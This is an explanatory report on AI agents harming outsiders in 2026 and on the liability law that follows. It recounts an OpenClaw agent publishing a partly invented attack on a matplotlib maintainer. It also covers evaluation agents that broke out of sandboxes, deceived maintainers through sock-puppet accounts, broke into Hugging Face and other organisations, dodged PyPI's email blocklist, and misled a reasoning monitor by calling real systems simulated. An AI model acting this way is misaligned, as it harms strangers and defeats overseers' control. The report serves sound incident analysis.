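Nobody checks an article before an agent puts it on the web, whereas an order to buy shares has to go through a broker. In February 2026, a self-hosted agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers review proposed code changes, known as pull requests, and decide which to accept. The main source is The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of four posts on Shambaugh's blog.

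### A rejected code change

Shambaugh had noticed that swapping one function for another could make parts of matplotlib slightly faster. He described the task on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and the maintainers reserved it for beginners. An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted the change. It had measured a 36% drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The agent's website identified it as an AI agent. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib required any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

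The agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists what it did next. It looked up Shambaugh's accepted changes and found that one was a speed-up of only 25%. It wrote an article accusing him of hypocrisy over this, published it on its website and posted the link under the closed request. The article named him in its title and attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom". The agent had also searched the web for personal information about him, and some details in the article were invented. One of the lessons it recorded in the log was "Research is weaponizable".

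The agent later posted an apology but left the article online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to its article rather than to his own post or the full discussion on GitHub. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that he had never said or written, as described in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh guesses that the reporter's AI tool made up the quotations because his blog blocks AI scrapers and the tool couldn't open it. Ars Technica withdrew the article and the reporter apologised.

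### What could have stopped the article

Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out, and closing the pull request was routine. The rule also protected a beginner's chance to learn how to contribute, which the speed measurements didn't capture. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task for beginners than it would have taken him to do it himself. The maintainers later decided that they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone, because the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine.

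The rule worked partly because the agent was easy to recognize. Shambaugh told the interviewer in Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he "totally got lucky", because the agent identified itself and clearly didn't write like a person. A rule against agents is much harder to apply to one that poses as a student.

The rule also covered only matplotlib's own pages. Shambaugh replied under the closed request that a personal attack like this would normally mean an immediate ban, but he held off to see what happened. A ban would have kept the agent out of the project without affecting the article, which was on the agent's own website. GitHub hosted that website too, and put the article online as soon as the agent uploaded it, without the human review that the code went through.

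GitHub could have removed the article, but Shambaugh asked it not to delete the account because he wanted a public record. Checking articles before publication, the way a broker checks orders, would be hard to justify. Many angry posts about a maintainer's decision are fair, and a filter that blocked this one would block some of those. Shambaugh told Weiss that he didn't think the post was libellous and that people should be able to publish such complaints, but he objected to giving the same latitude to a machine playing a role.

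The agent's owner later explained that they had switched between several models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did, and each was poorly placed to notice a pattern. That would weaken the kind of account review that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It explains less about the article itself, because whichever model wrote it probably had the instruction files, the closed request and the research on Shambaugh available, and could have declined on that evidence. Shambaugh thought that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if asked on their own websites. His posts don't identify the model that wrote it, so it is unclear whether a carefully trained model failed or the agent was using a laxer one.

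The owner had the best chance to prevent the harm. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the owner's personal data but not the people the agent dealt with. The owner told it to blog frequently so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages from it. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

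The owner had in effect cancelled OpenClaw's default instruction to ask before posting in public, apparently to save trouble. The owner says they didn't read the article before it appeared, and that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they replied only "you should act more professional". They left the agent running for six more days and have not explained why.

### The instruction file

The owner also published the agent's persona file, *SOUL.md*. It is combative and opens with lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, to push back if humans or other AIs try to bully it, and to champion free speech, but it doesn't ask the agent to attack anybody. The fourth post on The Shamblog stresses how ordinary the file is, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's training.

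It even contains rules against the behaviour that followed. One line recommends "Charm over cruelty", and a section headed "The Only Real Rule" tells the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information. The section describes everything else as fair game.

The rule probably failed because the rest of the file let the model see an attack as justified. Shambaugh had turned down working code because of who submitted it. A model playing a proud programmer who never stands down could treat that as bullying and an attack on him as pushing back. The article's talk of prejudice and discrimination fits this explanation. Shambaugh likewise told Weiss that the agent had not gone far outside its role, since people on the internet who see themselves this way do lash out. A precise instruction, such as never to publish anything about a named person without asking, would have left less room for interpretation.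 The AI Village agents apparently complied at once when Sage told them to stop sending unsolicited email.

The agent can rewrite even a precise instruction. Rathbun's owner didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others look like a model's work. The agent had also used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, early on and may have picked up ideas there. Possibly nobody chose the file's final wording.

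Before he saw the owner's file, Shambaugh had suggested that OpenClaw's default persona might be enough to produce the attack, since it too encourages an agent to have opinions and be resourceful before asking. The owner's version turned out to be more aggressive, so the incident is weaker evidence against agents with the standard files, though many owners edit theirs.

### Who was behind the attack

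Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without its owner's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one well-informed person's judgments, and the evidence for them is uneven.

It is unlikely that a person was posing as the agent, and the best evidence is the account's activity record. According to the third post on The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. The agent produced posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have researched and written them. The owner's statement also has spelling errors and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes.

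It is less useful for telling the first two explanations apart, because the owner could have sent a one-line order at any point in the 59 hours. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but noted that prompting one to do it is also trivial. Shambaugh relies heavily here on the word of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part, though he has some other evidence. The agent attacked nobody else and apologised, which would be odd for a troll, and there was little reason to expect the article to attract so much attention. Still, 20% may be a little low.

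If the agent acted alone, a model more reluctant to disparage strangers could have prevented the article. A setting that held each post until the owner approved it could have too, but only if the owner, who had written "dont ask me", read the drafts. If the agent had also drifted into its persona by editing its own file, locking the file would have helped too.

If the owner ordered the attack, an approval setting would have been useless. If the model had refused, the owner might only have had to change models, and they were already switching between several. The remaining deterrent would be the fear of being identified, which was slight. Shambaugh told Weiss that finding the owner would take subpoenas to GitHub and then to an email company. If a human wrote the article by hand, no safeguard built into agents would have made any difference, leaving only the website's host and the courts as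 possible protection.

Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters little to the rest of us, because either way harassment has become easy and hard to trace. A commenter on his second post disagreed, arguing that people who order such attacks benefit when everyone treats the attacks as a program's innocent mistakes. Shambaugh is right about the target, who faces the same article regardless, but the explanation matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to make models behave better or make agents' owners easier to trace.

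### The victim's own defenses

Shambaugh protected himself mainly by replying. He spent hours that same day writing his first post, so that people who searched for his name would find his side too, and he thinks it has worked for now. He was also unusually well prepared, having already removed his personal details from data brokers' files and frozen his credit reports. Because he knew a program had written the article, he wasn't afraid that an obsessed stranger might come after him, but someone who had never heard of OpenClaw would have had good reason to be.

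It is unclear how many other people AI agents have harassed. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked online whether anyone was collecting examples, and linked to this case. Matias (2026) expects both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

### New rules for AI contributions

Open-source projects were already writing rules about AI when the attack happened, mainly because of a surge in poor code. Shambaugh told Weiss that such submissions had increased several-fold, and that most still came from people using AI tools rather than agents acting alone. In January, the maintainers of curl, a data transfer program, had ended their bug bounty because of worthless AI-written reports, so honest researchers were no longer paid for reporting security flaws either.

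*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers 281 AI policies, mostly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. It found that 83.3% allow or encourage AI-assisted code and 14.9% forbid it. A smaller study a few months earlier, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), had found 78% in favour, so projects don't seem to be turning against AI. But about two-thirds of the 281 policies require a person to do things like review, understand or test the code, which rules out an agent working by itself. The larger study also found 26 explicit bans on autonomous agents, some of which name OpenClaw.

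Maintainers enforce these rules mostly by closing requests, often without comment, and by banning repeat offenders. Other measures are more inventive:

| Project | Measure |
|---|---|
| Vitest | Closes apparently automated requests after three days unless a real person responds |
| Kilo Code | Limits contributors to three open requests at a time |
| Docusaurus | Requires the team's approval before anyone submits a significant change |
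| Ghostty | Blocks people who submit bad AI code and puts them on a public list that other projects can use |
| PocketBase | Accepts requests only from existing collaborators, for the time being |

Vitest has a good test for unattended agents, because a real contributor only has to reply once. Ghostty's list resembles the reputation systems of mail providers and has the same weakness, because someone on it can open another account.

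A few projects address the agents directly. The maintainers of llama.cpp, which people use to run models on their own computers, tell fully autonomous agents in their policy to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Like robots.txt, this works only if the agent reads it and complies. Matplotlib's rule was also public, and Rathbun submitted code anyway.

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* once mainly asked people who used AI to make sure they understood their changes. It now bars bots and agents from opening requests or commenting, and rejects AI-generated answers to tasks reserved for beginners. It is unclear whether the attack prompted the change. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches computing skills, has similar rules. None of these rules applies to what an agent publishes on its own website.

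Beginners bear much of the burden of stricter rules. In a discussion among developers of SciPy, another scientific library, one maintainer proposed requiring first-time contributors to write their own code (Jake, in *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*). He wrote that too many newcomers were pasting a task into a coding agent and submitting the output, so a reviewer who answered them was in effect prompting the model. Another developer added that most of these people never come back. The Python tool mypy already closes pull requests from newcomers when a model wrote most of the code.

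Others in the discussion worried about how the rule would affect one-time contributors and beginners. Some useful contributors fix one real problem and leave, and they would have to redo finished work to comply. Beginners tend to start with tiny changes, which a hurried reviewer might mistake for machine-made filler. One participant had spent a whole afternoon correcting two typos for his first contribution, with the maintainers in the same room. Another developer pointed out that the people who read and follow the rules had never caused the problem.

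Hora and colleagues don't know how many legitimate contributors these measures drive away, or whether a project can keep the measures up for long. The maintainers probably can't count the lost contributors either, since a beginner whose first request disappears without comment may not try again.

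## The agent incidents of July 2026

In late July 2026 an open-source maintainer rejected a proposed change that turned out to hide malicious code. An AI agent had written the change. The agent belonged to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, and was supposed to be attacking a simulated network unrelated to the project.

The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into real organisations' computers. The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack so that developers know what safeguards it needs before release. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, a tester hides secret information on a practice machine and tells the agent to break in and find it. The testers, who were in effect the agents' owners, had told them to hack, but not to hack these organisations,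 so the incidents were closer to unprompted harm than to misuse.

### The maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

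Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report on the worst sequence of events. The agent searched GitHub for terms related to its exercise and seems to have mistaken an unrelated project for part of it. It offered the project a supposed fix for a crash, opened a second account to endorse the fix, and emailed both maintainers under invented names. A suspicious user ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly accessed, and publicly warned that the code was malware. The agent denied this from its first account, then planned a supporting comment from the second, timed to look like independent feedback.

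The maintainer's refusal and the user's warning did most to stop the attack. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. GitHub helped to clean up and confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service, but the institute does not credit GitHub with catching the malicious code.

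Scott Shambaugh had been lucky that the agent submitting code to matplotlib identified itself. AISI's agent posed as two people, so a rule against AI contributions would have done little to stop it. Checking the code protected the maintainer and the user, and this works whoever sent it. But somebody must have enough time and suspicion to check properly. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. Maintainers who face several times as many AI-written submissions as before will probably be less vigilant.

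The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone because, it explained, such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It was relying on the models' dispositions for this. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, but that doesn't explain everything, since some agents with the correct instructions behaved the same way. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, read the full prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes and had not broken any rules (Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). He may be right about the prompt, but a trained reluctance to deceive strangers is useful mainly when an owner's instructions don't mention strangers.

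The institute has found mixed evidence on whether Mythos 5 knew that it was deceiving real people, and plans an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute still called the case its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

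### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, faced many more agents. OpenAI was testing models on 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways around both restrictions and used shared software as a message board. Some guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to look for them.

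*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites a count of about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13. The damage was small for an attack of that size. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. The agents also took internal credentials, and some copied private test data into a public dataset.

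The agents didn't need most of what they were after. Many already had the answer that OpenAI's test required, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the public version of the test also checked how a solver had found the answer, a check that OpenAI's version did not include.

Hugging Face had better defenses than most outsiders. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. But the alarm doesn't seem to have reached on-call staff in time. The agents spread through internal systems over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to ensure that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. An outside summary of the company's later report, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, is less favourable.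 It says that several security layers produced signals, but nothing raised their priority, and they were not connected during the attack.

Hugging Face still ended the intrusion itself, without knowing whose agents were responsible. It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI called on July 20 to ask for help cancelling some credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the intruders.

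OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the software they had been misusing, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new board. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

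Because of these mistakes, Hugging Face had to mount an emergency response, bring in outside investigators and broadly replace its credentials. When its staff gave the attack logs to leading hosted models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a model can't tell a criminal's request from an honest one when the difference lies in the context, and in this case the blocked requests came from the victim. Hugging Face instead analyzed the logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but advised other defenders to have their own open-weight model ready before they need it.

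### The agents that declined

Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack. One read on the message board that others had got into Hugging Face's machines and wrote in its reasoning, "clearly unethical. We won't." Some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

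These refusals did not protect Hugging Face, because other agents were willing. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents would independently decline with a probability of 99%. The chance that all of them declined would be 0.99^1,200, or about six in a million. With a probability of 99.99%, it would be about 89%. Dispositions that look excellent in a test of one agent can therefore fail when many agents have the same opportunity, because one success is enough to cause harm.

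The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI concluded that its agents were too ready to adopt goals from one another and is now training models to distrust such instructions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, though they spent a total of only six days working at OpenAI's offices.

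### A gap in a registry's blocklist

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during exercises built by the company Irregular. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

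In one exercise Mythos 5 decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, but PyPI blocks some disposable email services. The model spent much of its session looking for a way around this, including a failed attempt to get money for a phone number, and eventually found a service that PyPI didn't block. It took about 1,300 actions to get from its first attempts to register to publishing the package, and an impatient human vandal might have given up long before that.

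PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside computers had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them, so ordinary programmers were apparently unaffected. One company's scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into a live database.

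Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with nearly the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, read some of their chat histories and deleted an account. An internal research model lost contact with its practice target and broke into an unrelated firm, but stopped when it recognised that the firm was real.

Hugging Face had noticed its intruders, but of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed theirs. The agents had used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, so these organisations were presumably the kind of outsiders who would remain exposed even if better-defended companies could protect themselves. They learned of the break-ins because Anthropic, which owned the agents, checked its own records and told them.

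### Anthropic's second account

In July Anthropic described the incidents as mainly a failure of its testing arrangements. It said the models had been misinformed and the newest had stopped when it learned the truth. Anthropic (2026) later withdrew much of that reassurance. When researchers reran the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. On September 10 it corrected two smaller errors, including the number of systems the research model had entered, which was one, not several.

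The second account is more critical of Mythos 5 in particular. The model's reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, but when researchers showed separate copies the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic couldn't establish how far the model believed its own explanations.

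Some of the follow-up experiments are more encouraging for outsiders. Researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with a banner added to the real company's system stating that access was not permitted. The model accessed the system in 23% of replays, down from 69%, and in most of those it only read from it. So a notice on a website may well restrain an agent that the site can't detect, if the model responds to such notices. When the user firmly told the model that access was prohibited, the share fell to zero.

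Researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped at once in 90% of the replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when three more steps of its own work came in between. OpenClaw passes its instruction files to the model on every turn, but they probably come before the record of recent work, so an owner's standing rule to ask first may have less effect during a long job.

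Giving an agent a way to quit also helped. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January incident had accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into a stranger's machine and read somebody's personal information. In replays of the research model's run, Anthropic added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and the model always used it within four turns of losing its target. Adding such a command would be almost no burden to an owner.

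### Replaying the scenario with newer models

To test newer models, Anthropic built a simulated internet and a hacking exercise that an agent could solve only by going outside its limits. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took an action such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

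The newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but progress has not been steady. The older Opus 4.6 scored 21%, Opus 4.7 scored 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 12%. Mythos 5 was an outlier, and Anthropic thinks a training decision probably contributed. It had trained one version on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. Another version skipped that training and was penalized for unnecessary questions. Employees found it much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic chose the more usable version and now considers dropping the training a mistake. The employees judged the model as its users would, and the people whose systems it might enter had no part in the comparison.

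The percentages don't predict how often agents harm strangers, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often real jobs resemble the exercise. Every model that caused severe harm had also reasoned, correctly in this case, that its surroundings or the people in them were fake. A model that lies to a simulated character might not lie to a real person, but Mythos 5 had called the real internet a simulation, so outsiders can't rely much on models telling the two apart.

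### What carries over to ordinary agents

Few owners ask an agent to hack anything, and the testers had switched off safeguards that come with the released models. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed. A separate check on dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of them. When OpenAI tested its models with the set-up and instructions that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

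How much of this applies to a self-hosted agent depends on which of the company's safeguards its owner keeps. A released model used through a company's interface probably still has the company's filters, but OpenClaw replaces ChatGPT's set-up and instructions with its own, so the hundredfold reduction may not apply. An open-weight model on a home computer has neither the company's filters nor its monitoring, and the agent usually has an open internet connection. Apart from the task, these conditions are close to those of the tests. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

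The kind of task may matter less than it seems. Anthropic also gave its models ordinary software and data jobs that they couldn't finish without breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that agents collecting data were probing public data services for weaknesses as early as March, after normal requests failed. An agent that can't get a shop's web page for its owner could probe the shop's site in the same way.

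A monitor can be misled by the reasoning of the model it is checking. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Similarly, Navinder Sarao's broker and regulators had accepted a plausible explanation for suspicious orders. A defense that looks only at an agent's actions can't be misled in this way, but it has less information to use.

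Testing firms are still making the same mistakes. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes another Irregular exercise, on July 29, in which a configuration error let OpenAI's models reach the internet and exploit a real website. OpenAI said it would review how outside testers use its models, and AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

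## Legal liability when the owner is anonymous or cannot pay

Victims of the July break-ins who wanted to sue knew which company to sue, OpenAI or Anthropic, and could expect it to have the money to pay. The man selling his camera may have only an email address for the agent's owner, who may have very little money.

A lawsuit would compensate the seller for his loss, and the prospect of being sued would give the agent's owner a reason to take care. In his survey of accident law, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, also counts the cost of the legal process, meaning the lawyers, the courts and the litigants' own time. If the buyer's agent invented a rival offer and the seller lost $80 as a result, that expense would probably rule out a lawsuit even if he knew who the buyer was.

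The type of liability determines what a victim has to prove. Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay even if they were careful. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness.

### When care costs more than it saves

Suppose an owner's agent has a 10% chance of causing an outsider $10,000 of harm. The owner could spend $50 worth of time restricting what the agent can reach and reading its drafts, which would cut the chance to 2%. That would prevent $800 of expected harm, so an owner who always had to pay for the harm in full would spend the $50.

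If the owner has only $3,000 and victims identify owners 30% of the time, a careless owner under strict liability can expect to pay 10% × 30% × $3,000, or $90, and a careful one 2% × 30% × $3,000, or $18. Care saves $72, so it is still worth its $50 cost. If victims identify only 10% of owners, the expected payments fall to $30 and $6. Care then saves only $24, so an owner who thinks only of money won't bother. The outsider's risk stays at 10% instead of falling to 2%, and a victim recovers on average $300 of the $10,000.

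An owner who is anonymous or can't pay creates what economists call the judgment-proof problem, named after people who can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied it with a model of accidents in which the people who might cause harm have assets worth less than the harm they could do. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had used the term both for defendants who can't pay and for "disappearing defendants", whom nobody catches.

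Neither anonymity nor limited assets would be enough alone to make this owner careless. If victims always identified him, the $50 he spends on care would save him an expected $240 in liability, even with only $3,000 to lose. If he had $10,000 and victims identified him 10% of the time, care would save him an expected $80. He stops taking care when his assets multiplied by the chance of identification come to less than $625, which is the $50 cost divided by the eight-percentage-point drop in risk. With $3,000, he takes care only if the chance of identification is at least 21%.

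Negligence gives an owner near that line slightly more reason to take care than strict liability does, because a careful owner then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. At a 20% chance of identification, care saves him $60 under negligence and $48 under strict liability. But under negligence, the victim of a careful owner's agent gets no compensation.

Having few assets also affects which precautions are worth taking for an owner. A cap on how many websites an agent may contact in a day might reduce the harm from $10,000 to $4,000 without making it any less likely. An owner with $3,000 would lose everything either way, so the cap saves him nothing. Liability therefore gives him little reason to limit the damage, which is a problem with software whose mistakes can spread to many people before anyone notices.

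Real owners don't make these calculations, and many would take care out of ordinary decency. Nobody knows how often owners are identified, either. But the example illustrates why a threat of liability that works on a company may not work on a person with a home computer and a spare email account.

### What California and Europe have changed

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers both an owner who retrained an open-weight model and one who only installed an agent. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm as the reason for the law, but its wording is not limited to chatbots.

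The change is limited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in an analysis that state law already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff suing for negligence still has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

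In the camera case, the owner could no longer say that the agent invented the rival offer by itself, but he could say that nobody would have expected a shopping agent to do that. That defense weakens as such incidents become better known. Lawyers at the firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), similarly warn that what passes for reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards settle.

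The lawyers also expect courts to find that the agent is not a legal person and to ask whether the person who deployed it had authorised its conduct. An owner who typed "get it cheap" certainly authorised some haggling, but it is much less clear that he authorised a lie. They add that contracts between companies about who bears the risk don't bind consumers. The same reasoning should preserve the seller's claims, since he never agreed to a model company's terms.

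The European Union has extended liability further for software makers than for software users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a victim doesn't need to show that the maker was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts may presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

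The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If a defective agent wiped the seller's family photographs, he might have a claim against its maker, but he would have none under the directive for selling the camera too cheaply. The directive also wouldn't cover an attack on somebody's reputation, like the one on the matplotlib maintainer.

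The directive also leaves a gap for self-hosted agents, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption is reasonable, since volunteers who give away code earn nothing from it and might stop if a stranger's accident could bankrupt them. Victims lose little from it when a company builds the code into a product it sells, because that company is liable for defects in the code. But when somebody downloads a free agent and connects it to a free model, there may be no such company. It is also unclear whether courts will treat releasing a free model to attract customers for paid services as commercial activity.

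A claim against the private owner depends on each country's ordinary rules about fault, because he is not a manufacturer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The presumption would have applied to private users only in limited circumstances, so it might not have helped the camera seller much. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

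### Lawsuits instead of rules in the United States

The Trump administration has made liability its main answer to demands for AI regulation. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle 2026) reported his view that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that an approval process would let companies escape product liability. He has a point, since a company would surely cite a regulator's approval of its model as a defense in court.

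Suing is difficult because somebody must have broken a law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes legal experts' doubts, including that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

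Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more hopeful about civil courts. He told a Senate hearing on September 30 that state tort law, under which people sue for wrongs done to them, could adapt to AI as it had to earlier technologies. But he agreed that intent was a problem in criminal law, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

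The chairman of that hearing, Republican senator Josh Hawley, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day with Democrat Chris Murphy. According to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and set different tests for operators and developers of agents. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

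Under those tests, an owner who asked for a cheap camera would still not be liable if his agent broke into the seller's system to get it, because he didn't know about the break-in. The seller's claim would be against the developer. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help people who receive threatening emails or invented offers.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released in October as a discussion draft, is broader. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a narrower model bill. According to its summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), developers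 of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and end users would not be liable under the bill. None of these proposals has become law, and bills that haven't passed lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

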